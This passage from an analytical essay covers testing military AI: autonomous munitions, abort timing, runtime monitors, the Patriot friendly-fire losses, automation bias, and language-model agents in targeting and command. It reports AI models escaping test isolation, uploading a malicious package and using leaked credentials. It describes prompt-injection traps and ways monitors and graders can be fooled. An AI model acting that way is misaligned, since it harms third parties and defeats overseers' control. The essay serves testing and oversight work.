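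That comparison can greatly change the number of tests needed. Suppose the army now attacks launchers with a weapon that hits something else on one mission in 200. To show that the launcher hunter is better, testers need 598 flights without a wrongful attack, a fifth of the 2,995 required by the fixed limit. If the alternative is to leave the launchers alone and lose aircraft, waiting six years for more evidence also leads to deaths. But the comparison requires a reliable error rate for the current weapon, and wrongful attacks are hard to count even when somebody is trying.

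Lieutenant Colonel Michael Pacini, a test squadron commander whom Prince interviewed, describes two extremes. The Air Force could test nothing and shift all the risk to its fighting units, or test endlessly and never deliver anything. This is a fair way to frame the choice when a fault endangers the crew or fails to destroy a launcher. The units that want the weapon suffer from both the fault and the delay, so they are well placed to judge whether 68% success is enough. A false engagement is different because the lorry driver it kills has no say in how long the testing lasts.

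Maven complicates the National Academies' answer. It had no formal performance requirements, so users accepted each model largely by agreeing with the Maven team that it did well enough under operational conditions. That made sense for software that helped analysts look through video. But the users' urgency was also a reason to field the bad update, and the testers were right to hold it back. The committee's broader point still holds, because it gives developers and testers a part in the decision too. Users can help to choose the failure rate and the confidence. Once those are set, the formula gives the number of clean tests required, however badly users need the weapon.

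An army that cannot wait six years can limit the munition to a narrower set of conditions for the time being. After 600 flights past fifty vehicles each with no false matches, testers would have about 30,000 encounters. If those are independent and representative, testers could rule out an error rate above one in 10,000. A rate of one in 10,000 is too high for ordinary roads, but over roads with no more than ten other vehicles per flight, it would keep false matches to one flight in a thousand. The munition could enter service over these quiet roads after 14 months, provided that they carry the same mix of vehicles as busy ones.

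## How would it test that people stay in control of the weapon?

The launcher hunter could fly 2,995 times without a false engagement even if its abort button did not work, because nobody would have needed to press it. To test control, testers have to create situations in which people need to intervene. American, Chinese, Indian and European experts agreed in CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) that tests should cover failsafe modes, especially in lethal autonomous weapons, and how people and machines work together. The paper's summary sets no pass marks, so an assurance organisation would have to set its own.

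### Seven functions and their pass marks

The pass marks below are invented. Most of the trial numbers come from the formula for clean records.

| Control function | What testers measure | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits before launch | Errors left after crews turn written orders into a search area, time limit and target list | No errors left in 299 plans, many of them by tired crews |
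| Knowing what the weapon is doing | Answers when testers freeze the screen and ask where the munition is, what it is tracking and whether it can attack now | 59 of 59 crews know whether it can attack; 90% of other answers are right |
| Stopping it | Time from the first sign of a mistake until the munition turns away | It turns away in time in 59 of 59 surprise trials |
| Safe behaviour when the radio link fails | What the munition does when testers cut the link at each stage of flight | On flights that require a link, no dive starts more than two seconds after the link fails, in 299 trials |
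| Staying inside time and area limits | Armed flight beyond either limit, including with false position signals | None in 2,995 bench runs and 59 flights |
| Resisting takeover | False commands or altered software that the munition accepts from a red team with a captured munition and a month to work | None, and the log shows every attempt |
| Explaining an attack afterwards | Whether investigators who did not see the flight can reconstruct the orders, images, scores, software version and operator's actions | A full account within an hour for 20 of 20 staged attacks, five of them under jamming |

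Even a perfect score on these tests supports only a limited claim. After 59 successful aborts, the organisation could assume in its assurance case that operators stop 19 mistaken dives in 20, but not that they stop them all. The red team's result cannot be expressed as a percentage, because the next team may know a trick the first did not. The organisation can only report how skilled the attackers were, what access they had and how long they tried.

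The functions can also interfere with one another. If the munition flies home whenever its link fails, an enemy can send every munition home by jamming the link. If the munition accepts only commands with a valid code, an operator whose code has expired cannot stop it. Testers should therefore run the abort trials with the security features on and a jammer operating.

ARLIS recommends testing the operator and the machine as one system, and measuring what matters instead of what is easy to measure. Finding out whether an operator would send an abort signal in time is more useful than checking on a bench that the munition obeys the signal, which is easier to do.

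### Eight seconds to stop a six-second dive

Suppose the army gives the launcher hunter a video link and an abort button. When the munition dives at the wrong vehicle, an average operator needs three seconds to notice, four to understand that the vehicle is a tanker and one to press the button. The dive lasts six seconds and the operator needs eight, so the munition hits the tanker before the operator presses the button. The button would pass every bench test, but it gives the operator no control over that attack. The weapon would not count as operator-supervised under Directive 3000.09, because the operator could not end the attack in time.

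The operator has less than six seconds. If the munition cannot pull out during the last second and a half, and the signal takes half a second to arrive, only four seconds remain. An operator who did everything twice as fast would have no time to spare.

Designers could make the munition announce its target and circle for 12 seconds before it dives, which would give the operator 16 seconds. That is twice the average time needed, but some operators will be much slower than average, so testers should report the slowest times too. The delay may also let the target escape, because a launcher driving at 36 km/h covers 120 metres in 12 seconds and could reach the trees.

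One operator may also supervise several munitions. If three signal mistaken targets at once, the operator aborts the first after eight seconds and the second after 16, just in time. The third hits before the operator can abort it at 24 seconds. The pass condition must therefore state how many munitions each operator supervises.

Operators who know that testers are timing their aborts will be more alert than they would be on a real shift. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the US Army's air defence centre, asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A realistic trial would hide one mistake in a long, uneventful shift. With eight-hour shifts, 59 trials would take 472 hours, which is feasible in a simulator.

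### What a runtime monitor can enforce

When people are too slow to intervene, a runtime monitor can still enforce limits that they set before launch. The launcher hunter's monitor might repeat these steps ten times a second:

1. Read the time and the munition's position, speed and heading from instruments that the recognition software cannot alter.
2. Compare the position from satellite navigation with an estimate from the munition's own motion sensors. If the two differ by more than a set amount, disarm the warhead.
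3. Calculate how far the munition would travel before it could turn back.
4. If that distance would take it over the boundary, override the AI and turn the munition round. If time is running out, disarm the warhead and fly to an empty field.
5. If the AI requests a dive, calculate where and when the munition would hit, and block the dive if either is outside the limits.
6. Record the readings and any override.

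The third step needs a safety margin. At 100 km/h, the munition covers 28 metres during a one-second delay and needs another 140 metres to turn. A strong tailwind could carry it 130 metres further, and its position estimate may be off by 100 metres. The monitor therefore has to act about 400 metres before the boundary. Applying that margin to all four sides of a 10 km by 10 km box cuts the area the munition can search from 100 square kilometres to about 85.

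The monitor is much easier to test than image recognition because its rules depend on only a few numbers. Engineers can read all of its code, and testers can replace the AI with a program that heads straight for the boundary at full speed. The hardest case is probably an enemy who falsifies the satellite signal. Motion sensors drift, so if the enemy shifts the signal slowly, the position estimates from the satellite and the sensors may stay close enough to pass the second step. The bench runs should include slow shifts as well as sudden ones.

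No simple rule of this kind can establish whether a vehicle is civilian. A monitor would need its own recognition software to do that, and testers would find this software as hard to test as the original. Planners can instead give the monitor a substitute rule, such as a ban on dives within 500 metres of a hospital. This would protect the building but not an ambulance ten kilometres away.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

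The US Army's Patriot system shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, who worked with air defence systems for more than 35 years as an Army psychologist, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the risk of misidentifying an object is much greater. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode, but ballistic missiles arrive too fast for manual control, and the Army came to rely on automatic mode after the 1991 Gulf War.

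Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading for the battery. The Patriot crew sent a coded "friend or foe" challenge, which friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically, and received no reply. They fired, and the missile killed both men aboard the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names them as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

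US Central Command blamed a failure of the Tornado's transponder and found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), agreed that the transponder had a fault but also found problems on the ground:

- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those that Iraq was known to have.
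- The battery lacked one set of friend-or-foe codes.
- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it had only a relayed radio link to its headquarters.
- The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

The British inquiry said the crew had about a minute to decide, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts it at less than ten seconds. The difference matters because a minute would have given the crew time to check. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

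Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and its pilot destroyed the battery with a missile, according to Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024). Nobody was hurt.

After the Tornado was lost, commanders put the launchers on standby so that crews could take a second look before firing. On 2 April the system showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Ding explains that Patriot radars working close together could create these "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18. CBS News reported that it killed the pilot, 30-year-old Lieutenant Nathan White.

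The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, nevertheless judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. Crews ran the system automatically and were trained to trust its software, which suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board also found that the friend-or-foe equipment performed very poorly and that batteries had too little information about what else was in the air. It recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training.

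Hawley doubts that more control for operators would be enough. After 1991 the Army reduced its crews' training and experience. In a 2003 briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that some of the skills officers needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied". In Hawley's view, a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. He is no longer sure what adequate training would be, because people are bad at staying alert for hours and then quickly working out what has gone wrong.

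### What tests could have shown

Ordinary test flights would almost certainly have missed these failures. Two aircraft were lost in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000, so testers would have needed about 61,000 similar sorties for a 95% chance of seeing even one loss. Testing for the failures deliberately would have taken far less work. Testers could have flown a friendly jet with its transponder off towards a battery that had lost contact with headquarters. They could have run two radars side by side to look for ghost tracks. In a command-post exercise, they could have frozen the screens and asked every officer whether a launcher could fire at that moment.

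Such tests are easy to design after the accidents, but the Army already knew about some of the weaknesses. Hawley reports that operational tests had shown Patriot misclassifying aircraft and missiles. The Army assumed that crews would compensate and never tested that assumption. The friend-or-foe equipment had also performed badly in many training exercises. A new test might have revealed the confusion over "ready", but failure to act on existing results contributed at least as much to the Tornado's loss.

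The problems continued after the war. During a 2006 test of software meant to fix many of them, crews still shot down simulated friendly aircraft too often. The Army's testers treated soldiers' performance as secondary and wanted to assess it mostly with questionnaires. Hawley objects that operators new to a system "don't know what they don't know". A questionnaire might show that a crew felt confident without showing that it had misunderstood the firing mode.

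Poor displays can mislead a crew even when the machine's data are correct. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking jet might. Ding found that the display did not show whether an aircraft's altitude was rising or falling, although one of the system's engineers had argued fiercely for such an indicator. Operators had to work this out from successive readings during combat. Testers could have discovered the problem by simulating an attack on a prototype and asking operators whether the aircraft was climbing.

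### Do operators trust machines too much?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Recent experiments have found less automation bias among soldiers than many critics of military AI expected.

The newest study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), used a replica of a real AI targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than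 when it came from the AI, but that this difference disappeared when they received more detailed information.

Shereshevsky says the team found no evidence of automation bias, but he warns against relying too heavily on a single study. Willingness to approve a strike is also different from skill at spotting a bad one. An officer who distrusts the AI in general may still fail to notice when it has mistaken a crane for a launcher.

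In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured such mistakes directly. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Each person judged whether ten aircraft were friendly or hostile from their wings and tails, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave advice, which was sometimes wrong, and the person could change their answer.

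In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%, including trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for skill and other differences. Military training may explain the gap, but the experiment cannot prove it, partly because the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025.

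The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably exaggerates their distrust. The number of trials behind it roughly matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch.

The error rates show how much an operator might add to the launcher hunter's safety. Suppose the software picks a wrong target on one flight in 100, and operators have enough time to abort. If they miss 8.3% of the mistakes, about one flight in 1,200 ends in a false engagement, just inside the limit of one in 1,000. If they miss 18.2%, the rate rises to about one in 550, and the weapon fails the test. Real operators could miss more than either figure, because a vehicle that fools the software may also fool a person.

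The public sample came from an earlier study, published in 2024, in which Horowitz and Kahn gave the same task to 9,000 adults. Over-reliance varied with people's experience of AI in a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little tend to be overconfident. A short introductory course might therefore make operators trust AI more without making them better at catching its errors.

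More accurate software can also increase over-reliance. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Testers should therefore repeat the surprise abort trials after an update that makes the software more accurate, since operators may have stopped looking for the few mistakes that remain.

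### Is supervision at machine speed real control?

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, expects parts of warfare to become too fast for people to intervene. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, he compares future commanders to coaches on the sidelines, who can change the general instructions but cannot step in during play. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too sharply, but nobody can halt a war that way. He still wants people to keep control, above all over escalation.

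Hawley thinks it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated weapon reliably. American air defences have long had to be under "positive human control", but he says officials often think "a warm body" at the controls is enough. He does not conclude that armies should give up automation, since operators who insist on approving every shot will be overwhelmed if dozens of ballistic missiles arrive together.

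Kahn and colleagues are more hopeful about training. Their cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser, whether AI or human, had been extensively tested, which is how a sensible supervisor should respond. But the survey took about 12 minutes and every round required an answer, so it provides little evidence of how people would behave in the eighth hour of a quiet shift.

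Other critics think the problem starts before the operator sees anything. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) argues that when institutions prize speed, AI can narrow the options before a commander realises there was a choice. An officer could then study each proposed target carefully and never learn what the software had left out. Better abort buttons would not prevent this, but testers could look for it by giving one group of staff the software's shortlist and another the full data, then comparing their decisions.

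The number of decisions matters as well as their speed. Shereshevsky contrasts a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that could propose 50 a day. One officer on an eight-hour shift would have less than ten minutes for each target. Giving each target an hour would take seven officers. An army can keep control at that scale, but only if it pays for the staff or accepts fewer targets.

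The two sides are partly describing different decisions. A commander who chooses the launcher hunter's search area and time limit controls those things however fast the munition flies. The abort trials can show whether an operator also controls each attack by a particular weapon. An abort button that takes eight seconds to use might satisfy the wording of the Senate committee's draft rules even if the munition's dive lasts only six seconds. The assurance organisation should disregard such a button in its assessment and require the munition to meet its limit on false engagements without an operator's help.

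For a ship under missile attack, officials might reasonably accept a weapon that nobody can stop mid-engagement. People would then control it mainly by deciding when to switch the automatic mode on and off. The crew would always have to know which mode the weapon was in, and in April 2003 the Patriot tactical director either did not know or forgot.

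## How would it test general-purpose AI models used in military decisions?

Before a crew fires a launcher hunter, someone at a headquarters decides where to send it. That person may use a language model, software that answers questions and drafts documents in ordinary language. Testers cannot examine a language model the way they examine the munition's recognition software, because the model does many kinds of tasks, few of which have a single right answer. Its mistakes are also well written, so a bridge it has invented may come with a grid reference and a load limit, just like a real one.

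Vendors replace these models every few months. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the Pentagon now requires its offices to adopt new models within 30 days of release. A thorough test could therefore finish after the military has stopped using the model being tested.

Agents are harder still to test. An agent is a language model with memory and tools that carries out a task in many steps and chooses what to read along the way. If testers add fog to an exercise and the agent responds by consulting different databases, they cannot easily tell whether the fog or the databases changed its answer. The agent may also treat text in a document it opens as an instruction, which gives an enemy a way to influence it. And small errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time, and never corrects itself, completes 30 steps without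 an error only 55% of the time.

### From the model to the headquarters

In June 2026 the Department of Defense announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents that will scan intelligence and offer options to commanders, and promised to test it rigorously. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* examines what rigorous testing could mean for such agents. The researchers collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and found that the practices rest on eight assumptions that are less reliable for agents.

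Testers can miss a dangerous action if they assume they can sort a system's possible actions into groups and try one from each. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent proposes moving a maintenance unit and also moving a unit that is screening the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Both proposals count as "unit reassignments", so a tester who tried only the first would not find the danger in the second.

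The paper proposes ten claims that an assurance case could try to support. Its main suggestions apply at three levels.

| Level | What it includes | What testers would measure | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model alone | Its answers to chosen inputs | Even developers cannot read its inner workings, so some faults appear only in service |
| Agent | The model with its memory, tools and control software | Every step it takes, how much identical runs differ, and whether a separate checker blocks forbidden actions | No agreed way to tell a sensible change of priorities from drift away from the commander's aim |
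| Deployed system | Several agents, their operators and the organisation around them | How far a planted error spreads, and whether plans that are sound separately conflict when combined | No tested threshold for withdrawing approval, and no criteria for adequate supervision |

Testers have to measure early on how much results differ between identical runs, because otherwise they cannot tell whether an update has changed anything. According to the paper, the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents are smaller than the variation between runs.

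An agent's memory needs a separate check because what the agent stores can change its behaviour after approval, even if nobody installs an update. Testers could keep an unchanged copy of the approved agent and give it some of the requests that the working agent receives. If the two agents' answers differ by more than the normal variation, the working agent's memory has probably changed its behaviour, and the organisation could reopen the approval.

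The researchers ran no experiments of their own. Many of the methods they collected come from preprints, and nobody has validated them in a military headquarters. Classified programmes may be further ahead than the public documents suggest. The ten claims don't cover human supervision, which has to be tested in trials with human subjects, such as the surprise trials for the launcher hunter's abort button.

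The paper is therefore more useful for deciding what to measure than for judging what a good result would prove. Its most practical advice is to make narrower claims. Nobody could show that an agent is "safe for planning", but an organisation might be able to show that the agent lists launcher sites in one district, from five named databases, accurately enough for an officer to check.

### Scoring a target list

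Suppose testers invent a war with 50 enemy launcher sites and fill its databases with reports and images of mixed quality. They keep a list of what is really at every position on a separate computer. They ask a language model for a list of launcher sites to attack, with the coordinates of each, any civilian sites within 500 metres, and a level of certainty, where "confirmed" means at least 95% sure. The model lists 40 targets.

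| What testers check | Result | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a launcher site within 50 metres of the coordinates? | 35 of 40 | Two sites are real but misplaced, and three do not exist |
| Does the list mention the civilian sites nearby? | 9 of 12 | It omits two clinics and a school in a former barracks |
| Are the "confirmed" targets right? | 17 of 20 | The model counted three copies of one report as three separate reports |
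| How many real launcher sites does the list include? | 37 of 50, counting the two misplaced ones | The model never opened one of the databases |

The testers should not combine these results into one score, because a good result for finding launchers could then make up for missing a school. Each check needs its own pass mark, and the strictest should be for civilian sites. The last check matters because a model could do well on the other three by listing a single target.

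The "confirmed" targets were right 85% of the time instead of 95%. This is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove false certainty, because a model that was right 95% of the time would still make three or more errors in 20 about 8% of the time. Thirty errors in 200 would be much stronger evidence. To show with 95% confidence that the model omits fewer than one civilian site in 100, testers would have to check 299 sites and find no omissions, which would take about 25 lists like this one. The sites would have to differ, because 25 lists for the same town would mostly repeat the same test.

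Testers should also make the same request several times. If the model leaves the school off 30% of its lists, one run will probably not reveal the fault, but nine runs have a 96% chance of revealing it. Testers should check the log of each run too, because the model might produce a correct list in a way that may fail next time. For example, it might include the school only because it happened to open a local bus timetable, without ever opening the no-strike list, the register of places that forces must not attack.

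Some of the requests should contain traps. AI models tend to agree with the questioner, according to Katrina Manson (Bateman and Manson), so an officer in the exercise could ask the model to "confirm" a launcher site that is really a dairy. Testers could also hide an instruction in an intercepted message telling the model to ignore a convoy, or include a school that the main database still lists as a barracks ten years after it was converted.

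Ordinary software can catch some errors without any judgement. Suppose one of the misplaced sites has two digits swapped in its grid reference, 34178 instead of 34718, which moves it 540 metres. A program that compares every coordinate with the document it came from would reject that entry. A similar program could block any target within 500 metres of a place on the no-strike list unless a named officer approves it, but neither program would protect a school that is missing from the list.

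Testers may want another language model to grade the thousands of lists that these exercises produce. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* reports that rewording the marking instructions can change such a grader's verdicts, and that a persuasive explanation can mislead it even when the agent's actions are the same. These graders are useful for choosing which lists people should read first, but people should decide whether the model passes.

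The organisation should give the same exercise to experienced staff without the model. If they find only seven of the 12 civilian sites, the model's nine is an improvement, but still too few to let it work unchecked.

### Checking that a test is sealed off

A realistic test gives an agent working tools, and those tools may reach real systems. In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's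 database.

Anthropic's first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), covered three of the incidents. At the time, the company regarded them as closer to operational failures. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also behaved recklessly and had discounted considerable evidence that the systems were real. Tests before release had not revealed how serious the problem was. When Anthropic recreated the worst case in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The company is cautious about applying these rates to the real world because the newer models acted only after stating that they were in a simulation, which was true in this test.

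Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. An assurance organisation should therefore test the isolation before it tests the agent. A tester could try to reach the outside world from the agent's machine, using every tool the agent will have, and try again after each change to the set-up. A separate device could record all traffic at the boundary and cut the connection if anything gets through. These checks should continue during the exercise, because an agent may find a way out that the testers missed. OpenAI disclosed in July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

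An agent that plans launcher-hunter flights could send a real crew a search area from a fictional war if its exercise network had a live link to a field unit. The exercise should use codes that real launch equipment rejects, so that any order that leaks out of the exercise has no effect.

### Claude in the Iran campaign

American forces had used Claude in a war before Anthropic published its assessment. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, puts drone video, satellite images, radar and intelligence reports on one map. Staff can use the map to select a target, compare the available weapons and order a strike. Claude has supplied the system's language functions, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*.

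The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. CSIS says American forces used Maven to help hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The total reached 13,000 in 38 days, or about one every four minutes, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. Use of the classified version rose 89% from one month to the next. At one point the system was processing about 20 billion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of words that language models read and write). CSIS's estimates imply roughly 80,000 users, which would mean about 250,000 tokens a day for each user. Nobody could check all of that text, so any audit would have to rely on samples.

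Accounts differ on what Claude itself did. According to The Decoder, the Washington Post reported that the combined system suggested hundreds of targets, ranked them by importance and gave precise coordinates. A source told CBS News that Claude's main task was to sift and summarise intelligence reports, and that people still ran the targeting process. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as a sophisticated interface that helps Maven's other parts work together and does not recommend targets directly.

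These accounts could all be true if other software found the targets and Claude helped staff to search and sort them. That role would still matter to testers, because a summary that omits "former" before "barracks" can lead to the same strike as a wrong identification.

On the first day of the war, a missile killed at least 175 people at a girls' school in Minab. The building had once belonged to the military base next door and was fenced off from it some time between 2013 and 2016. According to Defense One, a preliminary Pentagon investigation found that American intelligence had apparently missed the change. Defense One concludes that targeting had become too fast for people to verify the data. That is plausible, but the records had been wrong for about ten years, and a slower staff using them might have made the same mistake. Neither Defense One nor Breaking Defense reports that Claude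 proposed or ranked the school.

The published figures measure how much work the system did, not how well it did it. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the White House said all the targets were legitimate, while news organisations reported destroyed civilian buildings. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said his office was testing its algorithms diligently, but the department declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples of what the system had produced. The figures are consistent with one strike in 1,000 hitting the wrong place, which would mean 13 such strikes, or one in 100, which would mean 130. To judge Maven's accuracy, outsiders would need to know how many of its suggestions staff rejected, how many strikes hit something other than the intended target, and how often staff made such errors before they had the system.

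### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon was trying to remove Claude while its forces were using it in Iran. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and the company refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the use of Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

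The Pentagon argued that Anthropic's restrictions could disrupt military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who set out its reasons, cited the company's ability to alter the model and its guardrails. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad, which he said raised concerns that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested this episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no back door or remote "kill switch".

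Anthropic defended the restrictions by arguing that AI is not yet reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violates fundamental rights, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The company also accused the government of punishing it for its views on AI safety.

The courts have split. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that in August a federal judge in California struck down a parallel designation under a different law as unlawful retaliation. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that the law does not require a bad motive. It gave little weight to the lack of a kill switch, because the company shapes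 each new version through training and the department cannot rely on models "trapped in amber". The dissenting judge thought the law covered deceptive and subversive acts, not a supplier that enforces its restrictions openly. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Writing on 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court probably would.

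Testing could settle parts of this argument. It could show whether an AI model is reliable enough for a particular weapon, and the answer may differ between a ship's defences and a munition over farmland. The court rulings and news reports cite no test results on this question from either side. Testers could also measure the risk that worried the Pentagon by keeping a fixed copy of each approved version, running every new version through exercises the vendor has never seen, and counting how often it refuses a lawful request. Those tests would reveal a change before staff came to depend on the new version. They could not determine whether a company should be able to limit what an army does with its product, which is a matter for contracts and law.

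### From one vendor to eight

On 1 May the Pentagon increased the number of AI companies cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google are among those that have reached agreements with the Pentagon. Michael said that the department would never again depend on a single model.

Having several suppliers makes one company's decision or one model's fault less likely to stop a whole headquarters' work, but it requires much more testing. Kane and Chaudhry say the Pentagon has not added evaluation staff or infrastructure to match. Palantir says its software can work with many models, but a good result for Claude on the target-list exercise would be little evidence of how its replacement would perform, since the new model may read the same databases differently.

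The number of uses is growing too. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that every American combatant command had Maven by September, and that the Pentagon was extending it to logistics, readiness and budgeting. If eight vendors each released four versions a year and the military used every version for six kinds of task, the organisation would have 192 combinations of version and task to test each year. It could run stored exercises automatically for all of them, but it would not have enough experts to examine every result. The experts should start with the tasks in which a mistake can kill someone, such as producing target lists. The military could begin using a new model for budgeting before they had finished those checks.

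## Can testing show that an autonomous weapon is lawful?

Testing can show how often the launcher hunter attacks the wrong vehicle and how much damage its warhead does, and lawyers need both facts. But whether a particular attack is lawful also depends on things no test can measure, such as how much a launcher matters to the battle at that moment.

### The review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to review whether international law would prohibit using a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The duty covers weapons a state buys as well as those it develops. The treaty binds Britain. The United States never ratified it, but long-standing American policy and military regulations also require legal reviews, according to *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI* (Callahan, 2025).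 For most autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 adds a preliminary review before formal development. The United States publishes its review process but not its reviews of particular weapons, as *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* points out, so outsiders cannot see which test results the lawyers relied on.

Legal reviewers judge a weapon in its normal or expected use. In a position paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) argues that they can do this only if they can anticipate how the weapon will behave. It adds that any change to how a weapon selects or attacks targets requires a new review. A retrained launcher-hunting weapon would therefore need a new legal review as well as new tests.

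### When do errors make a weapon indiscriminate?

Under the principle of distinction, armed forces may attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. The law also prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, either because they cannot be aimed at a specific military objective or because their effects cannot be limited as the law requires.

An error rate is good evidence on this point. If 40% of the launcher hunter's flights included a false match, a lawyer could hardly describe the weapon as directed at launchers. That description would be much easier to defend if there were one false engagement in a thousand flights. The law sets no error rate at which a weapon becomes indiscriminate, so lawyers have to decide whether the measured rate is low enough.

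They also need a separate rate for each condition, because an average can hide an unlawful use. Suppose the munition makes a false engagement on one flight in 10,000 by day and one in fifty at dusk. If 4% of its flights are at dusk, it meets the overall limit of one in a thousand. But a commander who launches it at dusk takes a risk twenty times the limit.

Test results can also change what a commander is responsible for. The ICRC considers an attack indiscriminate if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes. Once testers have reported that the software mistakes combine harvesters for launchers, an officer who sends the munition over a harvest can foresee that it may strike them. An army can't avoid this responsibility by testing less, because the ICRC also considers it indiscriminate to activate a weapon without knowing what else might trigger it.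 The test report should therefore list the objects that the software misidentified as well as the number of errors.

A correctly recognised object can still be an unlawful target. Some objects, such as tanks and warships, are military objectives by nature. Others qualify only while the enemy is using them, such as a civilian lorry that carries soldiers in the morning and food in the afternoon. Air-defence launchers are military objectives by nature, so their status seldom changes during a munition's flight. But a launcher that its crew has just handed over under a local ceasefire looks the same from the air, and a munition could pass every recognition test and still be unable to distinguish it from one the enemy still holds.

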